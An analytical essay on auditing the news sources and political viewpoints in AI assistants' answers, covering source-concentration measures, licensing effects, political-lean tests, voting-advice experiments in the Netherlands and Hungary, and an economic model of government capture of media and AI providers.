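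Another weakness of outlets per citation is that it tends to fall as researchers collect more answers, because outlets start to repeat. Comparisons are therefore fair only between assistants with similar numbers of citations. In the Hungarian data, the measure ranges from 0.26 for ChatGPT to 0.74 for DeepSeek, but some of that gap comes from DeepSeek's shorter citation lists.

A second version of the effective number is 10,000 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), calculated from the outlets' shares of citations. The shares MJRC has published are enough to put bounds on it. ChatGPT's citations about Hungary are equivalent to about 14 to 19 equally cited outlets, a number that is low partly because the EU's websites count as one outlet. For all ten assistants combined, the number is above 70. MJRC concludes from the combined data that "nothing here is concentrated", but that data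 doesn't describe what any one user sees. Weighting each assistant by its number of users would bring the result closer to ChatGPT's.

### Real conversations and a comparison with Google News

In most audits, researchers write the questions, which may differ from the ones other people ask. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, avoided this problem by analysing 24,069 conversations, held between March and May 2025, from a website where people compare the answers of two AI search systems side by side. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

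| Provider | News outlets cited | Share of the top 20 | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 |

Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google, even though its top 20 outlets have a smaller share of citations. As with assistant C, this is because Perplexity cited many outlets only once or twice.

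Yang also measured how much the models' news sources overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while models from different providers scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Switching providers would therefore change the sources someone sees much more than switching to another model from the same company.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, the political leaning and quality of the outlets had no statistically significant effect on which answer users preferred. Users tended to choose the longer answer. This gives less reason to hope that competition will improve the mix of sources. However, these users were testing AI systems for fun and are not typical news readers, and many of their questions were about technology or entertainment.

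Minici, Consonni and colleagues compared three models with Google News in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025, revised May 2026). Every evening for a week in May 2025, they requested the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. Google News returned 1,677 results from 291 websites, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini returned 1,657 results from only 127 websites.

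Google News showed an average of 19.8 outlets per topic, Gemini 15.2, Claude 13.1 and GPT-4o-Mini 11.1. The difference between Gemini and Google News could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o-Mini had a significantly higher Gini index than Google News, meaning that it spread attention less evenly, although the abstract describes the models in general this way. All three models are now several generations old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

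To check whether the results were stable, the researchers also ran the same requests on GPT-4o-Mini ten times for ten topics. They compared runs by dividing the number of links that two runs shared by the number in either. The median was 0.8, so most links recurred, but a single run would still miss some.

### Are licensed partners cited more often?

Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly known OpenAI partnerships. GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its results. The researchers compared the systems on the same topics, so the partners' general popularity can't easily explain the difference. The partnerships may not explain it either, because OpenAI may have signed deals with outlets its models already used heavily, or its search index may favour them for some other reason.

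In the German study *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues put news questions to both the ChatGPT website and the API, which lets other software send questions to the model. They collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. The Decoder reports that Welt and Bild, which belong to OpenAI's partner Axel Springer, received about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the API. Welt was the most-cited source on the website and 61st in the API.

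Welt's popularity was the same in both cases, so something in the website's setup must favour it, but OpenAI has not explained what. The result is also a problem for other audits, because researchers often automate their questions through the API, which may not show them what website users see. Minici and colleagues used the API and still found an advantage for partners, perhaps because they asked in English about other topics.

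A later German audit, in which the think tank Agora analysed 4,811 citations from five assistants, had similar results. According to *The new gatekeepers*, by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs, ChatGPT cited Welt more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. The other four assistants each cited a public broadcaster most often.

The largest dataset comes from two companies, Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, which matched 129.3 million citations across seven AI platforms. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, reports that news pages from OpenAI's partners averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations in June 2026, versus 6.9 for other publishers' pages. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no comparable advantage on those companies' products. The ChatGPT comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI mostly signs deals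 with large, well-known publishers, which might get more citations anyway.

Licensing deals can easily get too much credit for how often a news source appears in an assistant's answers. IPPR found the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, but also in 53% of Gemini's, which that deal can't explain. Yang's data also give reason for caution. The Financial Times received 7% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and did not reach the top 20 for Google or Perplexity, as one would expect if deals mattered. But Business Insider, an Axel Springer title, had a larger share with Perplexity than with OpenAI.

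The evidence that ChatGPT favours its partners is fairly strong, especially for Axel Springer in Germany. There is little sign that AI companies in general favour the publishers they pay. A better test would compare an outlet's citations before and after a deal with those of similar outlets that signed nothing. Researchers can only do this if they are already running an audit when the deal begins.

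Blocking has a clearer effect than licensing. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its work, and in IPPR's test it did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. But Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the questions that produced a summary, and Perplexity cited it for 36%.

### Why the broadcasters' accuracy study answers a different question

The best-known test of how assistants handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, and context. They did not measure the mix of outlets in the answers.

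The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in about a third and major inaccuracies in a fifth. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to a BBC announcement that beSpacific republished. The study appeared in October 2025, so these are not current error rates.

The EBU's journalists judged sourcing one answer at a time, whereas a source audit measures the range of sources across many answers. The EBU and BBC toolkit lists faults such as invented links and incorrect attribution. An assistant that correctly cited the same news agency in all 3,000 answers could therefore get a perfect sourcing score from the EBU, even though its effective number of sources would be 1. An assistant that drew on a hundred newspapers could still score badly if it misquoted them.

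Vogler and colleagues measured accuracy and choice of sources separately. More than 90% of the answers they checked were correct, although many relied on foreign sources for Swiss news. Their accuracy figure looks far better than the EBU's partly because they checked only whether the assistant answered the question correctly, not whether it represented its sources faithfully.

### What source audits miss

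Audits count the sources that an assistant shows, which may not be the ones that shaped the answer. A model can repeat what it learned from a newspaper in training without naming the newspaper. It can also list an article that contributed nothing or only a single date, and an audit counts that article the same as the one behind the main argument. MJRC puts sources that an assistant "used or cited" in one category because outsiders can't tell them apart. To find out whether an article was used, researchers would have to remove it from the search results and see whether the answer changed, which usually requires the company's cooperation.

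Some sources are also hard to follow up, because 26.6% of the Hungarian citations named an outlet without linking to it. Mistral Vibe, which looked the most diverse, linked to only 12% of its sources. The small regional newspapers it names make its answers more credible but get no visitors in return.

Personalisation is another gap. IPPR switched it off, and Vogler and colleagues stopped ChatGPT from learning across chats. This makes the results easier to repeat but less representative of what people see when their assistant remembers months of conversation. Minici and colleagues described the user in the system prompt as rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left- or right-wing. None of the 16 combinations significantly changed the results. This is only mildly reassuring, because a one-line description is a weak substitute for a long chat history.

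People who pay for an assistant may also see different sources, and MJRC's results don't cover these users. Researchers don't know enough about how people phrase political questions either. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), from the German media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, examines whether people type keywords or full sentences and how often the chatbot searches the web in response. An audit that uses only polite, complete questions could miss much of what happens in everyday use.

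Results also go out of date. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by as much as 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. A newspaper could look dominant in an October audit and rarely be cited by November. The EBU wants independent monitoring to continue for this reason. A monthly audit of 50 questions would probably be more useful to a regulator than a much larger audit every two years.

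### What would a good mix of sources look like?

Any audit needs a baseline to compare its results with, and researchers use different ones. Yang classified outlets by the politics of the people who share them and found that all three providers' citations leaned left. Minici and colleagues compared assistants with Google News and found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude showed more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. Both findings could be true of the same assistant if it leans left but Google News leans further left. Headlines about "left-wing" or "right-wing" sourcing are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

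Equal shares for every outlet would be a poor target, since a conspiracy blog would get as much space as a national broadcaster. Asking an assistant for more variety can also give space to unreliable sources. When Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues requested a broad range of sources, the ChatGPT website listed 1.9 times as many sites, but these included more hyper-partisan sites and some that did not exist.

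Matching assistants' sources to what people already read is a more appealing target, but it would preserve existing concentration. The Decoder reports that the sources ChatGPT showed on its website had a 45.5% overlap with Germany's most popular news outlets, compared with 27.3% for the API. In a country with a captured press, such as Hungary before the 2026 election, matching what people read would spread the capture to assistants. Ratings of outlets' quality avoid that problem but give whoever writes them a great deal of influence.

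The Leuven team that designed the Media Pluralism Monitor faced the same difficulty and measured danger signs instead. That approach would also suit assistants. People who disagree about each newspaper's ideal share might still agree that something is wrong if one outlet supplies half of an assistant's citations, if a licence moves a newspaper from 61st place to first, or if questions about national politics produce no domestic journalism. For example, one of the five most-cited sources for political questions in Hungarian was the website of Tisza, the party that won the election. An auditor could flag that without first deciding how often the assistants should have cited a news site such as Telex.

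## Measuring the range of viewpoints in the answers

The sources an assistant cites don't reliably indicate the views in its answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that researchers gave two political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited only a handful of conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on both quizzes. It runs on Perplexity, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except which sources it shows. Researchers who want to know which views people get therefore have to test the answers themselves.

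### Lean, range and similarity

An assistant's lean is the side its answers favour on average. Its range is the number of different positions the answers include. Similarity is the extent to which two or more assistants present the same positions.

Each can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose five parties hold positions on raising the retirement age, from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour), and an answer gives equal space to every position it covers.

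| | Assistant A covers | Assistant B covers | Lean of each | Range of each | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 3 | complete |
| Only lean changes | 0, +1, +2 | 0, +1, +2 | +1 | 3 | complete |
| Only range changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | complete |
| Only similarity changes | −1, 0, +1 | −2, 0, +2 | 0 | 3 | one third |

Range is a form of internal pluralism, and low similarity is a form of external pluralism. In the third case, a test of political lean would find nothing wrong, even though users hear only the compromise. In the last case, someone who uses both assistants hears all five positions.

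In real models, political lean and the range of positions a model will express can change separately. *POW* (2025) mapped 27 models and found that later ones tended to lean further left by default but would also express a wider range of positions. Individual models covered between 1% and 67% of the political map. These percentages measure what a model will say when asked to take on a role, which may be a much wider range than an ordinary user hears.

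### Questionnaires

The most common test is to give an assistant a political quiz designed for people. Brookings used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, and Pew's Political Typology Quiz, which has 16 questions. The researchers put each question to seven chatbots three times, using a new chat each time, and recorded the most frequent answer. If a chatbot declined, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options.

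Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered leaned left. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, a chatbot from the conservative network Gab, scored furthest right on both quizzes but gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions.

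People rarely ask an assistant to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", and the format of a question affects the stance a model gives. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared three ways of asking for a model's stance on the same issue. Multiple-choice questions and prompts built around a quotation gave the same stance in 75.8% of cases, but all three methods gave the same stance in only 48.9%. Some of the disagreement came from refusals and from answers that missed the point, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the models lack a stable lean.

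The result also depends on whom researchers compare the models with. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models looked fairly moderate beside American legislators and judges, but all of them fell on the Democratic side when compared with voters. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that matches people with political parties. They found that larger models leaned further left and that the language of the questions changed the results.

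The leftward lean is probably real, at least for American politics, because it also appears in studies that use quite different methods. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes an experiment by Röttger and colleagues in which models wrote about debated issues, and the texts were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'.

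A single score for political lean hides differences between users. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models shift strongly towards the politics a user has stated. If an assistant moves left for one user and equally far right for another, its average lean stays the same, but each user hears more of their own side. Researchers who test only new chats with no information about the user will miss this shift.

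### Paired prompts and the providers' own tests

In a paired-prompt test, researchers ask an assistant for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. They check whether the assistant helped both sides equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applied this test to six models, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics.

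| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Even-handedness measures whether an assistant favors one side, while the column on opposing views comes closer to measuring the range of viewpoints in its answers. An assistant that told every user what they wanted to hear could get a perfect score for even-handedness, since it would serve both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness but mentioned opposing views in fewer than half of its answers. That is partly reasonable, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay wants one side. But a person who only asks for the case against raising the retirement age may not hear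 the case for it.

The comparison between companies is less reliable than the method. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. In a check, it agreed with GPT-5 on whether the responses were even-handed for 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But two models can agree because they miss the same problems, and these two did not always apply the standard in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

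OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that ranged from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's view with charged language;
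- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side and omitting others;
- refusing without a good reason.

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. One-sided coverage, the fault most relevant to the range of viewpoints, was among the three most common. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

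OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political answers could show bias. OpenAI excluded web search from the test, so the result doesn't cover answers that depend on retrieval, including most answers about a parliamentary vote held the day before.

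Brookings criticises both companies' tests for a lack of transparency. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, because Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions. Both companies also tested models that they have since replaced, and results can change even if the test design stays the same. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the traits chatbots associated with particular candidates shifted over time.

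The providers' scores and the independent quizzes conflict less than they seem to. The quizzes test which side a model picks when it has to choose, while the providers' paired prompts test whether it helps both sides equally well. A model can lean left on a quiz and still write equally good essays for the left and the right.

Researchers can also ask users to judge slant. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), people who rated both individual answers and whole models perceived a leftward slant on American topics and preferred more neutral answers. If researchers compare ratings from supporters of different parties, they don't have to define neutrality themselves. But users rarely notice omissions, and they may call an accurate answer slanted because it contradicts their party.

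### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting advisers

Voting-advice tests have a clearer right answer. Researchers give an assistant a list of views that matches one party's positions and check whether it names that party.

The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the general election of 29 October 2025. It built profiles from the statements in two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, and asked the chatbots for the three most suitable parties (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and that the authority used 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

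The top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot, according to the authority's announcement, *AP warns* (2025). Each party had the same number of profiles, so a perfect adviser would have named every party equally often. With 15 parties, for example, any two would together get about 13% of the recommendations.

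The authority called this a "stofzuigereffect", or vacuum-cleaner effect. Progressive profiles mostly ended up with GroenLinks-PvdA and conservative ones with the PVV. The Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even for profiles that matched them exactly. GroenLinks-PvdA and the PVV were also forecast to win the most seats. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a large party on the right side of the spectrum is "a safe choice" for a system that predicts likely text.

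The test shows why lean and range need separate scores. *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the PVV got 30% of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA 25%. Averaging left and right would show only a mild tilt, even though almost no recommendations went to centrist parties.

Smaller parties probably do even worse in local elections. Beeble, a company blog, reports that the authority tested five chatbots before the 2026 municipal elections and that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties often win many of the votes.

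### The Hungarian test

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, ran a smaller test before Hungary's election in April 2026. On 23 and 24 March, researchers prompted the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungarian with five profiles based on positions from the Hungarian voting aid Voksmonitor. They asked either whom to vote for or how closely the views matched each party, and repeated each request ten times, which produced 200 answers. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gives preliminary results for the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza.

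| Ten answers to "Who should I vote for?" | ChatGPT, Tisza's views | ChatGPT, Fidesz's views | Gemini, Tisza's views | Gemini, Fidesz's views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the matching party | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Mentioned Tisza | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Included parties that weren't standing | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

ChatGPT presented the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. DK was a small party with little chance of entering parliament, so a Tisza supporter who followed the advice would probably have wasted their vote. When asked for percentages, ChatGPT scored many parties but never Tisza. Its scores also varied between answers, with the same Fidesz profile matching the Socialist party MSZP by 25–35% in one and 60–70% in another.

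With only ten answers per cell, the exact percentages mean little. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in four. But chance can't plausibly explain why Gemini recognised Fidesz ten times and Tisza once. The profiles also matched a party's positions exactly, which few real voters would do, so the task should have been easier.

Outdated training data is a likely cause, since both assistants kept discussing parties that weren't standing. In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, written for Liberties, Arning (2026) says there is no sign of intent. Someone who saw only the answers might well have suspected intent, because the answers favoured the government and hid its strongest opponent. MJRC's source audit didn't reveal the problem, because the assistants often cited Tisza's own website.

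Tools built to inform voters may do better. The German chatbot Wahl.Chat answers from party manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed a question. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a similar design and found that people learned more about the parties without changing their opinion of them. The Dutch government is more sceptical. In a reply to parliamentary questions about keus.nl, a voting aid built on Claude, it argues that answers from such models stay unreliable even under very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

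### How many independent voices?

Both ChatGPT and Gemini failed to recognise Tisza's positions, so a Hungarian who used one to check the other would have gained little. Suppose a country has four assistants, and each leaves the trade union's objection out of 30% of its answers about pensions. Someone who asks all four will miss the objection less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴) if the omissions are independent, but 30% of the time if all four always omit it together.

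A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of voices. If there are k assistants and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then:

effective number of voices = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging k independent errors of similar size divides their variance by k. When the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by the factor in the formula, so the k assistants reduce it as much as that number of independent assistants would.

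With four assistants and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6. This correlation would arise if the four behaved identically half of the time and independently the other half. Someone who asked all four would then miss the union's objection about 15% of the time. Adding more assistants hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families make the same errors. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, in 1,000 cases that 100 people had also judged. All nine disagreed with the human majority in 51 cases. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) ran a similar test with models that judged the quality of answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)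 compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

| Study | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.74–0.82 | about 1.2 |

The forecasting figure probably exaggerates the problem, because two forecasters who independently give an event a 50% chance will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction if it happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that models may err together simply because some questions are hard. But Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7–14% of the accuracy the panel lost on the main dataset.

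Similarity between assistants also affects the measures of market concentration. If H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) divided by 10,000, the formula for assistants of unequal size becomes 1/(H + ρ(1 − H)). Sensor Tower's user numbers give an H of about 0.31, equivalent to 3.3 equally sized, independent assistants. Using Kohli's correlation of 0.39 for ρ reduces the equivalent number to 1.7. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for omissions in answers about politics.

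Studies of ordinary text find strong similarity too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a similarity scale where unrelated responses scored 0.1–0.2, different models' responses to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". But the scale measures overall similarity of meaning, so two answers about pensions could score high because they share a subject, even if they reach opposite conclusions.

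Direct comparisons of political stances have more mixed results. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same side on every issue, but no other two models did. Mistral and DeepSeek favoured Russia's claim to the Kuril Islands, and the rest favoured Japan's. Every model except DeepSeek, which is subject to Chinese state censorship, agreed that China does not respect minority rights. A second assistant may therefore add more on a territorial dispute than on American domestic politics, where most models lean the same way.

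*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the convergence to overlapping web data, similar training objectives and similar alignment training. Companies don't have to coordinate for it to happen. Computer scientists call this convergence "algorithmic monoculture", a concept that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. They showed that a shared method can be the best choice for each user and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures affect all of them at once.

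### What should neutrality require?

Every test of political lean or range of viewpoints depends on some idea of a fair answer. Anthropic's standard is equal treatment, which means the same depth, engagement and quality for opposing views. Outsiders can check it by swapping the parties in a question, without deciding who is right. It also suits unelected companies because it does not let their staff favour a party. New parties stand to gain the most, since ChatGPT should have treated Tisza and Fidesz equally under this standard, however little its training data contained about Tisza. But it is hard to decide which parties qualify. An American test can pair Democrats with Republicans, but an answer about Dutch pensions that gave 15 parties equal space would be almost unreadable.

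Balancing views in proportion to their support leaves that decision to voters. The most widely held positions would get the most space, much as some broadcasters allocate election airtime. This helps users understand which proposals might become law, and it avoids making a fringe party look far more important than it is by giving it a fifth of every answer. Anthropic similarly suggests that an ideal evaluation might weight its test topics by public opinion. But proportional balance favours whoever is already strong, and support can change faster than training data. The Dutch chatbots, which sent most people to the two parties leading the forecasts, behaved as if they followed an extreme version of this rule.

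People who want answers to follow the evidence would reject both rules for questions of fact. If a pension fund will run out of money in 2041, an answer should say so even if a party with 40% of the vote denies it. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes the researcher Hagendorff, who objects that studies assume left-leaning answers are a fault. He thinks this amounts to arguing against alignment, the effort to make models helpful, honest and harmless. If accurate answers favor one side, removing the lean would make them less accurate.

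However, evidence can't settle whether it is fairer to raise the retirement age or taxes. Accurate answers can also still be slanted, as Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) point out in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*. And someone has to decide what counts as evidence. A US executive order requires the models the government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but Brookings notes that the order treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological.

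One answer can partly combine the three standards. It should base the year the fund runs out on evidence and give the main arguments for and against the reform equal treatment, and it can add how many seats each side has. Some sentences will still be hard to classify. For example, "The reform hits manual workers hardest" is a factual claim and also the union's best argument.

Voting-advice tests avoid most of this dispute. When someone enters a major party's exact positions and asks whom to vote for, all three standards require the answer to mention that party. Given Tisza's positions, ChatGPT left the party out of eight in ten answers.

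## How a government could capture a model provider

ChatGPT probably left Tisza out of its voting advice because its training data was old. A government that wanted an assistant to leave out a party would have to give the provider a reason to comply. Economists have worked out what it costs to silence newspapers and broadcasters. Much of their reasoning also applies to assistants, which are cheaper to silence for several reasons.

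### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, imagine a government that has done something serious enough to lose it the next election. Every media outlet can prove it, and each decides whether to publish or to keep quiet in return for a favour. The model has four quantities:

- n is the number of independent outlets.
- a is what an outlet earns from the story if no other outlet reports it. If m outlets report it, each earns a/m.
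- r is what staying in power is worth to the government.
- τ is the transaction cost, meaning how many euros the government must spend for an outlet to gain one euro. It is high where laws and prosecutors make favours hard to give.

In the model, one report is enough to inform every voter, so silencing only some of the outlets achieves nothing. Suppose all the outlets but one have agreed to keep quiet. The last one could publish alone and earn a, so it will refuse any favour worth less than that. A favour worth a costs the government τa. Every outlet is in the same position, which means that the government has to pay each of them as if it were the only independent voice in the country. The total is nτa, and capture is worthwhile if:

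nτa ≤ r, or n ≤ r/(τa)

For example, suppose an exclusive about a looted pension fund is worth €2 million to an outlet, the government spends €1.50 for every euro an outlet gains, and staying in power is worth €20 million to the government. Silencing each outlet then costs €3 million. With six outlets, the total is €18 million, so the government pays them all. With seven, it is €21 million, so the government doesn't pay and the public learns about the fund. If two of the seven merged, the government could afford to silence them all.

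Having more outlets protects against capture only because each silenced outlet makes an exclusive more valuable to the rest. If the government had to pay each outlet only the share it would have earned had everyone published, a/n, silence would cost €3 million in total, however many outlets there were.

Besley and Prat also consider who owns the outlets. They expect state-owned media to be the easiest for a government to influence (the lowest τ). Outlets whose owners have other businesses that the government can help should also be easy to influence. For example, two of Italy's three leading newspapers once belonged to the group that controlled the carmaker Fiat, which stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports. Foreign owners should be harder to influence because they depend less on the government.

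The evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. In a sample of 88 countries, the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market and 5.2 years where it did not. Where the five largest papers had more than 75% of the market, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 elsewhere. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude, and causation could run the other way, since a leader who stays for 12 years has more time to take over newspapers. There is also evidence from Peru, where the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept records of his bribes in the 1990s. He paid media owners about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

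### Does the model fit assistants?

Three assistants have 84% of users in Sensor Tower's figures, and capturing three outlets would cost only €9 million in the example above. New providers are also unlikely to appear quickly, because training a leading AI model costs far more than launching a news website. In an extended version of the capture model, outlets enter the market until expected revenue no longer covers the cost of starting up, so higher entry costs lead to fewer outlets and easier capture.

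For now, newspapers and broadcasters still count towards n, so a government that bought every assistant but no newspaper would leave most voters informed. But the assumption that one report informs everybody is weakest for people who rely on a single assistant. Silencing that assistant keeps them uninformed whatever the newspapers print, so partial capture can be worth paying for.

An assistant also earns very little from a scoop. It doesn't investigate the pension fund, and few people would subscribe because it mentioned the scandal. If a is close to zero, the formula implies that the government can buy silence for almost nothing. But the model leaves out the damage to the provider's reputation if the public found out that it had sold its silence. If that loss is L and the chance of discovery is p, the price of silence becomes τ(a + pL). When a is zero and L is €1 billion, silence costs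 the government €15 million with a 1% chance of discovery and €300 million with a 20% chance. By making discovery more likely, outside testing of assistants could therefore raise the price of silence, much as competition for scoops does among newspapers.

Income from other business makes a provider harder to capture in one way and easier in another. A provider that sells coding tools to thousands of companies won't change its answers for a sum that would rescue a local newspaper. But it needs permits, chips, export licences and public contracts, and each gives a government something to offer or withhold.

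In Besley and Prat's model, the government can only make offers, but real governments can also make threats. Paying seven outlets costs seven times as much as paying one, while a government that threatens them spends nothing if they all give in. Having more providers protects against threats only if some of them refuse and punishing them would hurt the government.

Foreign ownership protects users more from their own government capturing an assistant than from the provider's home government doing so. The Hungarian government had few favours to offer OpenAI, so τ, the transaction cost of rewarding a provider, was high. It is much lower for the US government. In most countries, a foreign government is therefore best placed to capture a popular assistant.

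### How Hungary's government captured the press

In *Growing threats to media pluralism and the independence of the media*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Grippo (2026) stresses that media capture works through "seemingly legal means". The best-known case in the EU is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, whose party, Fidesz, rarely had to ban anything.

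One method was takeover by the government's allies. Euromedia Ownership Monitor's *Hungary* (2025) describes how Andy Vajna, then the government's film commissioner, acquired the television channel TV2 in 2015. In 2016 the publisher Mediaworks suspended Népszabadság, the largest opposition-leaning daily. Daily News Hungary's *Dismissals from Mediaworks started today* reports that Mediaworks' Austrian owner sold the publisher soon afterwards to a company that analysts link to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán. In 2018 several owners gave their media companies to a new foundation, KESMA, overnight and without payment. The government exempted KESMA's creation from competition scrutiny, and the foundation came to coordinate nearly 500 outlets.

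Most foreign owners have left Hungary's media market. Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026) counts 17 foreign media companies in April 2026, down from 57 in 2010, with the Swiss publisher Ringier among the last to sell. One would expect this if foreign owners are harder for a government to influence and it would prefer to deal with other owners.

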